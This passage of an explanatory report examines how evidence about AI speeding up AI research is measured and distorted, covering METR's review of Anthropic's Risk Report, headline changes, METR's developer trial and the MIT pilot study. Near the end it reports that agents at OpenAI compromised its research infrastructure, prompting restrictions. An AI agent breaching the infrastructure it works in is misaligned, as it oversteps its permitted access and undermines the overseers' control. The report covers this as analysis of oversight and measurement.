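METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. One reviewed the original Risk Report, and the other assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. Anthropic planned to clarify that one person had never directly answered the main question, and to describe the improvements to the model's tools as "modest", as the survey had. In correspondence, Anthropic maintained that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". The corrections would make the account of the survey more accurate, but they wouldn't address the answer options or the gap between full automation and acceleration.

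Anthropic had already rewritten its threshold on 2 April, a week after METR sent it a draft list of disagreements. The new version separated replacement from acceleration, so evidence against replacement could no longer rule out acceleration. Anthropic said it made the change because readers had found the old wording unclear, and it didn't mention METR.

By August, Anthropic was addressing the speed of research more directly. According to a report carried by the investment platform Webull, its next Risk Report said AI had significantly sped up AI research at the company but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February.

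### Inferring speed from replacement, and replacement from use

The February survey contains some evidence that AI can speed up research without being able to replace a researcher. Staff who judged that Anthropic's model couldn't soon do a junior colleague's job also estimated how much it raised their productivity. The median estimate was 100%, or twice as much output. By Greenblatt's method, that would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. The estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, and if the highest were true of everyone, progress would be 2.4 times as fast. These estimates are no more reliable than the survey's other answers, but a model's inability to replace a junior researcher doesn't imply that it adds nothing to productivity.

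Heavy use also doesn't prove that a model can replace the research staff. Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code and leads about a quarter of its measured R&D work, but showing that it could "fully substitute" for them would require evidence about the rest of the work.

Companies have reasons to rely on indirect evidence. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its older threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Direct tests would also be slow and costly. To test whether a model could replace entry-level researchers, a company could build the tools it needs, give it an entry-level research job and compare its work over several months with that of new employees. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, so a three-month trial of Opus 4.6 would have ended after a stronger model had arrived.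 Testing whether AI has doubled the pace of progress would require several generations of models and an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

For this kind of risk, a company can at least get evidence from its own work. Google says it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own success at speeding up research is useful evidence of what its models can do. With weapons, by contrast, a company has to worry that somebody else will try harder than its testers did. METR recommended that Anthropic track the efficiency of its algorithms over time and its spending on research inputs. These records wouldn't isolate AI's contribution, but they come closer to measuring what a speed-up threshold describes than a question about junior staff does, and they are cheaper than a trial.

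The evidence also affects whether anyone outside the company has to check it. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the policy doesn't require the review that might catch the mistake. METR's review of the February report was a pilot, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. Since the end of April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an external review even when the policy doesn't require one. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

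## How do news reports and critics change what a claim says?

Most people hear about AI research automation from headlines, viral posts and critics, and few read a company's system cards or risk reports. Changing a single word in a retelling can turn a claim about adoption into one about capability or impact, even if the number is still right.

### From "leads" to "drives"

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude collaborated or led on more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, and did none of it fully autonomously. Mint reported all of this and defined the levels of AI involvement. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts quotation marks around "leads" even in the headline, which warns readers that the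 word has a special meaning.

Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, used "drives" in the headline and "driven" in the first sentence. Driving research could mean doing it, directing it or speeding it up, and only the first is close to what Anthropic measured. Ghaffary also called the figure the "clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but Anthropic's index doesn't measure speed.

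Ghaffary's conclusion was probably right, but clearer evidence for it already existed. Five weeks earlier, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) had reported Anthropic's judgment that AI made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast.

Other headlines worded the claim differently. Reuters ran *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and a second article in the Indian newspaper Mint was headlined *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak retold a Washington Post report under the headline *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*.

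| Report | Claude's role in the 26% | The figure of about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mint, first article | "leads", while a human supervises | Collaborates or leads |
| Ghaffary | "drives" and "leads" | Collaborates |
| Reuters | "leads" | Collaborates |
| Yeni Şafak | "directing", while humans supervise | Collaborates or leads |
| Mint, second article | Leads "end-to-end under supervision" | Collaborates or leads |

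"End-to-end" changes the claim more than it seems to. At this level, Claude completes *most* of a task. Anthropic found no work at the next level up, where Claude completes the whole task. Yeni Şafak writes that Claude is "directing" the research, but two sentences later it says humans are providing "supervision and direction".

Reuters and Bloomberg described the 90% as collaboration alone. That description is defensible in ordinary English, since a person who supervises Claude is also working with it. But a reader who treats "leads" and "collaborates" as separate categories would add 26% to 90% and get 116%.

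*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, kept the phrase "collaborates and above" and explained how Anthropic had sampled about 15,000 tasks. It also compared the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars, which is misleading because a level 4 car can drive itself unsupervised under set conditions, while a task at AL4 has a supervisor by definition.

People may also extend the trend behind the 26% figure in a straight line, which reaches 100% in early 2028. Even if that happened, people would still assign, supervise and approve every task, but "AI will lead 100% of AI research by 2028" sounds like a forecast of research without people.

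### From 80% of the code to 80% of the engineers

Anthropic's June essay reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes a viral post that turned this figure into a claim about staff. The post, which began with "BREAKING", said that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had revealed that 80% of its engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI found no primary source for the statement. It doesn't name the post's author and quotes only a few words of the post, so this account of it is second-hand.

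A share of code can't be converted into a share of engineers. Suppose two of a company's ten engineers let agents write all their code and merge 4,000 lines each, while the other eight type 250 lines each by hand. Agents have then written 80% of the 10,000 lines, but only 20% of the engineers have "moved to agents". If all ten engineers used agents for 80% of their code, the share of code would also be 80%. In neither case does that figure show whether the company has changed whom it hires or how it organises its teams, though the post's wording suggests that it has.

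News organisations mostly kept the claim about code, but their versions differ too. The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline about the same essay. That figure comes from Anthropic's leaders, who include scripts and experimental code, so it doesn't contradict the 80% figure for merged code. In The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, "its" could refer to Anthropic or to Claude. Readers who take it to mean Claude would wrongly think that the model had written most of itself. The merged code also includes Anthropic's products, and the model itself consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, not code that someone writes. Further down, The Next Web did keep the important qualification that human review had become the new bottleneck.

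Nolan's *Fortune* article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), reported both the 80% figure and the eightfold rise in code per engineer, but left out Anthropic's warning that the second figure overstates the gain in productivity. Enterprise DNA, a company that sells AI training, went further by calling the eightfold rise a "multiplier" and telling organisations that they would capture more of it if they invested in their staff's AI skills.

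Amodei's 90% forecast lost its conditions in a similar way. He told Benioff that it had come true "on many teams". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many" to "most" in the text and left the teams out of the headline. The line under the headline added that this raised productivity "roughly tenfold", which doesn't follow from the 90%.

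Some reporters were more careful with figures that were just as easy to misread. Jungco explained that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

### "AI makes developers slower"

Critics can also get a number right but change what it means. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The Register, a technology site, reported the result under the headline *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, which Bucknell University reproduced. The headline leaves out that the trial had 16 developers, who used tools from early 2025 on projects they knew very well.

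The critic who posted the article on the Bucknell page hoped it would reach chief executives planning to cut staff because of "AI hype". The trial is a fair objection to such plans, since an executive who dismissed programmers because their colleagues were enthusiastic about AI could have made an expensive mistake. The critic described the set-up accurately and didn't claim that AI can't write code. Citing the trial as proof that AI can't write code would confuse impact with capability.

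Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the slowdown they measured does not imply that AI tools are useless in other realistic settings, or that future models won't speed up developers in the same setting. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both facts contributed to the slowdown, and considered the results consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

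The paper also contains evidence that AI could do much of the coding. In preliminary results, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for tasks on several of the same projects, but they usually left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

A tool can write working code and still slow people down. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its answers. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

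lmorchard, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, noticed "plenty of 'I told you so'" as the result spread, and objected that it contradicted a month of personal experience with AI-assisted coding. This is a weak objection, because the developers in the trial also felt faster. The blogger's other point, that the sample was small and the scenario specific, is much better.

The trial is also old, and METR thinks newer tools probably help developers more. An enthusiast could misuse METR's second experiment too, by quoting the 18% time saving for returning developers without mentioning that the confidence interval included a slowdown.

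### What the MIT report on pilots counted

A month after METR's paper, Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab published *The GenAI Divide*, a report on how businesses use generative AI. The headline of Estrada's *MIT report* (2025) was that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots "are failing", but the article made the narrower claim that most attempts to increase revenue rapidly had not worked. Fortune (2025) described how investors treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, a conclusion the research did not support.

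Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) tried to find the basis for the 95% figure. The closest it found was a chart of the "steep drop from pilots to production" for tools built for a specific task, unlike a general chatbot. Futuriom asked, "Is 5% of 20% Actually 95% of Nothing?" The figures seem to mean that out of every 100 companies, 20 had piloted such a tool and five had put one into production.

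If so, 15 of the 20 companies that ran a pilot, or 75%, had not put a tool into production. The "95%" also includes 80 companies that never ran a pilot. Some of the 15 pilots might still have been running. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, called on Project NANDA to release its full data or retract the report.

A failure rate of 75% would still be high. But a pilot can fail because the tool can't do the job, because nobody connected it to the customer database, or because the manager who wanted it left. The number of pilots reaching production measures adoption, and people would need to know why the others stopped before inferring anything about capability.

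The same report also found a lot of AI use. According to Fortune (2025), workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Critics who counted only the official projects would therefore miss most of the companies where people used AI. (Personal use doesn't prove that AI helped, as METR's trial shows.)

### When missing effects count against AI

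Sceptics are sometimes right to infer a lack of capability from a lack of impact. If AI could double a programmer's output, cost very little and had been available to nearly everyone for years, the effects should be visible. If they weren't, it would be reasonable to doubt that AI could double a programmer's output.

How much to doubt it depends on how likely we would be to see an effect if the capability were real. Suppose a sceptic starts out giving a 50% chance that a tool doubles programmers' speed, and then sees no clear rise in a country's software output. The probabilities in this table are invented:

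| How people use the tool | Chance of no clear rise if it works | Chance of no clear rise if it doesn't | Sceptic's new estimate that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of programmers, for a month | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| Nearly all programmers, for two years | 10% | 99% | 9% |

In the first case, even a tool that works would raise total output by only 5%, which is easy to miss among other changes, so the sceptic can conclude almost nothing from the missing effect. In the second case, a working tool's effect would show up unless something unusual hid it, such as a severe bottleneck in code review or a bad measure of output.

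For this argument to hold, a tool has to be cheap to run and its output easy to check. Otherwise, people may have good reason not to use it. The tool also has to be in wide use. Computers arguably weren't in 1987, because they were still a small part of the capital stock, so the missing productivity gains Solow pointed out were weak evidence against them.

Becker and colleagues made a version of this argument on a small scale with METR's trial. Developers used AI on about 84% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, so a lack of use can't explain the lack of benefit. The researchers drew the modest conclusion that AI may be less capable in real use than common benchmarks suggest. That conclusion was sound for the tools of the time, and it is compatible with their list of what the trial doesn't imply.

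The argument from missing effects doesn't yet work against AI in the leading laboratories, because heavy use there is too recent. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI were still running for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. If agents did most of the research for several years and the models improved no faster than they did in 2024, sceptics would have a strong case, unless there was good evidence that progress would otherwise have slowed.

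### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

People may also use a system less because they have found it to be *more* capable than they thought. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on its unreleased Astra model to more secure environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

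In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning with models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%. The restrictions did not make Astra less capable, and OpenAI had imposed the second set because the model seemed too good at hacking. But someone who saw only the 59.2% figure might have concluded that Astra had disappointed its developers.

The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as many chips as Astra's class (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2 ≈ 2.9). Astra's class therefore started with about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI also reports anecdotes of researchers finding other uses for chips they could no longer use with Astra.

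So the 59.2% doesn't show that OpenAI's research activity also fell. The restrictions may still have hindered research even though the total held steady, because an experiment on an older model may teach researchers less than the one they had planned. These chips were for training and testing models, so the case isn't direct evidence of how much researchers used agents as assistants. But it shows that a security rule can change a usage figure within days. A rule requiring people to approve more experiments could lower the 26% in the same way.

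### Why the words change

Documenting that a word changed is much easier than finding out why. Lack of space is a poor explanation for Bloomberg's headline, which would have been shorter with Anthropic's "leads" and "26%" than with "drives" and "over 25%". It is a better explanation for the loss of a qualification such as "on many teams", though cutting those three words also makes the story more exciting.

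Some coverage has an obvious commercial interest. Enterprise DNA's article about the eightfold "multiplier" leads to a sales offer. State of AI's piece correcting the viral post ends with an advertisement for Outlever, a content-marketing firm. The advertisement says it is no accident if the piece caught the reader's attention. State of AI suggests that the number went from describing code to describing people because a claim about headcount is more threatening and so spreads further. This is plausible, but it is a guess about a stranger's motives.

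Claims about the motives of AI companies are also mostly conjecture. Nolan reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares the week before it published its June essay, and that some observers suspected it of trying to create hype. The suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic also warned that its most striking figure was an overstatement, and it would have had little reason to do so if it only wanted to impress investors.

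People who want AI development to slow down may have a reason to emphasise how fast it is going. Kahn reported OpenAI's figures alongside a call by its chief scientist, Pachocki, for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's essay combined its figures with a proposal for a verifiable pause. But someone may also call for a slowdown because they see research accelerating. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to obtain rules that would hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects this, and the accusation isn't evidence that any particular number is wrong.

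The best-documented cause is that measures of use are the easiest to collect. OpenAI can easily count the code its researchers produce, but it writes that measures closer to research progress are complex to develop and validate. So a journalist covering whether AI is speeding up research will usually have a figure for the share of code or tasks done with AI. Critics also rely on easy measures. A company can tell a survey whether its pilot reached production, but it may not know how it would have done without the tool.
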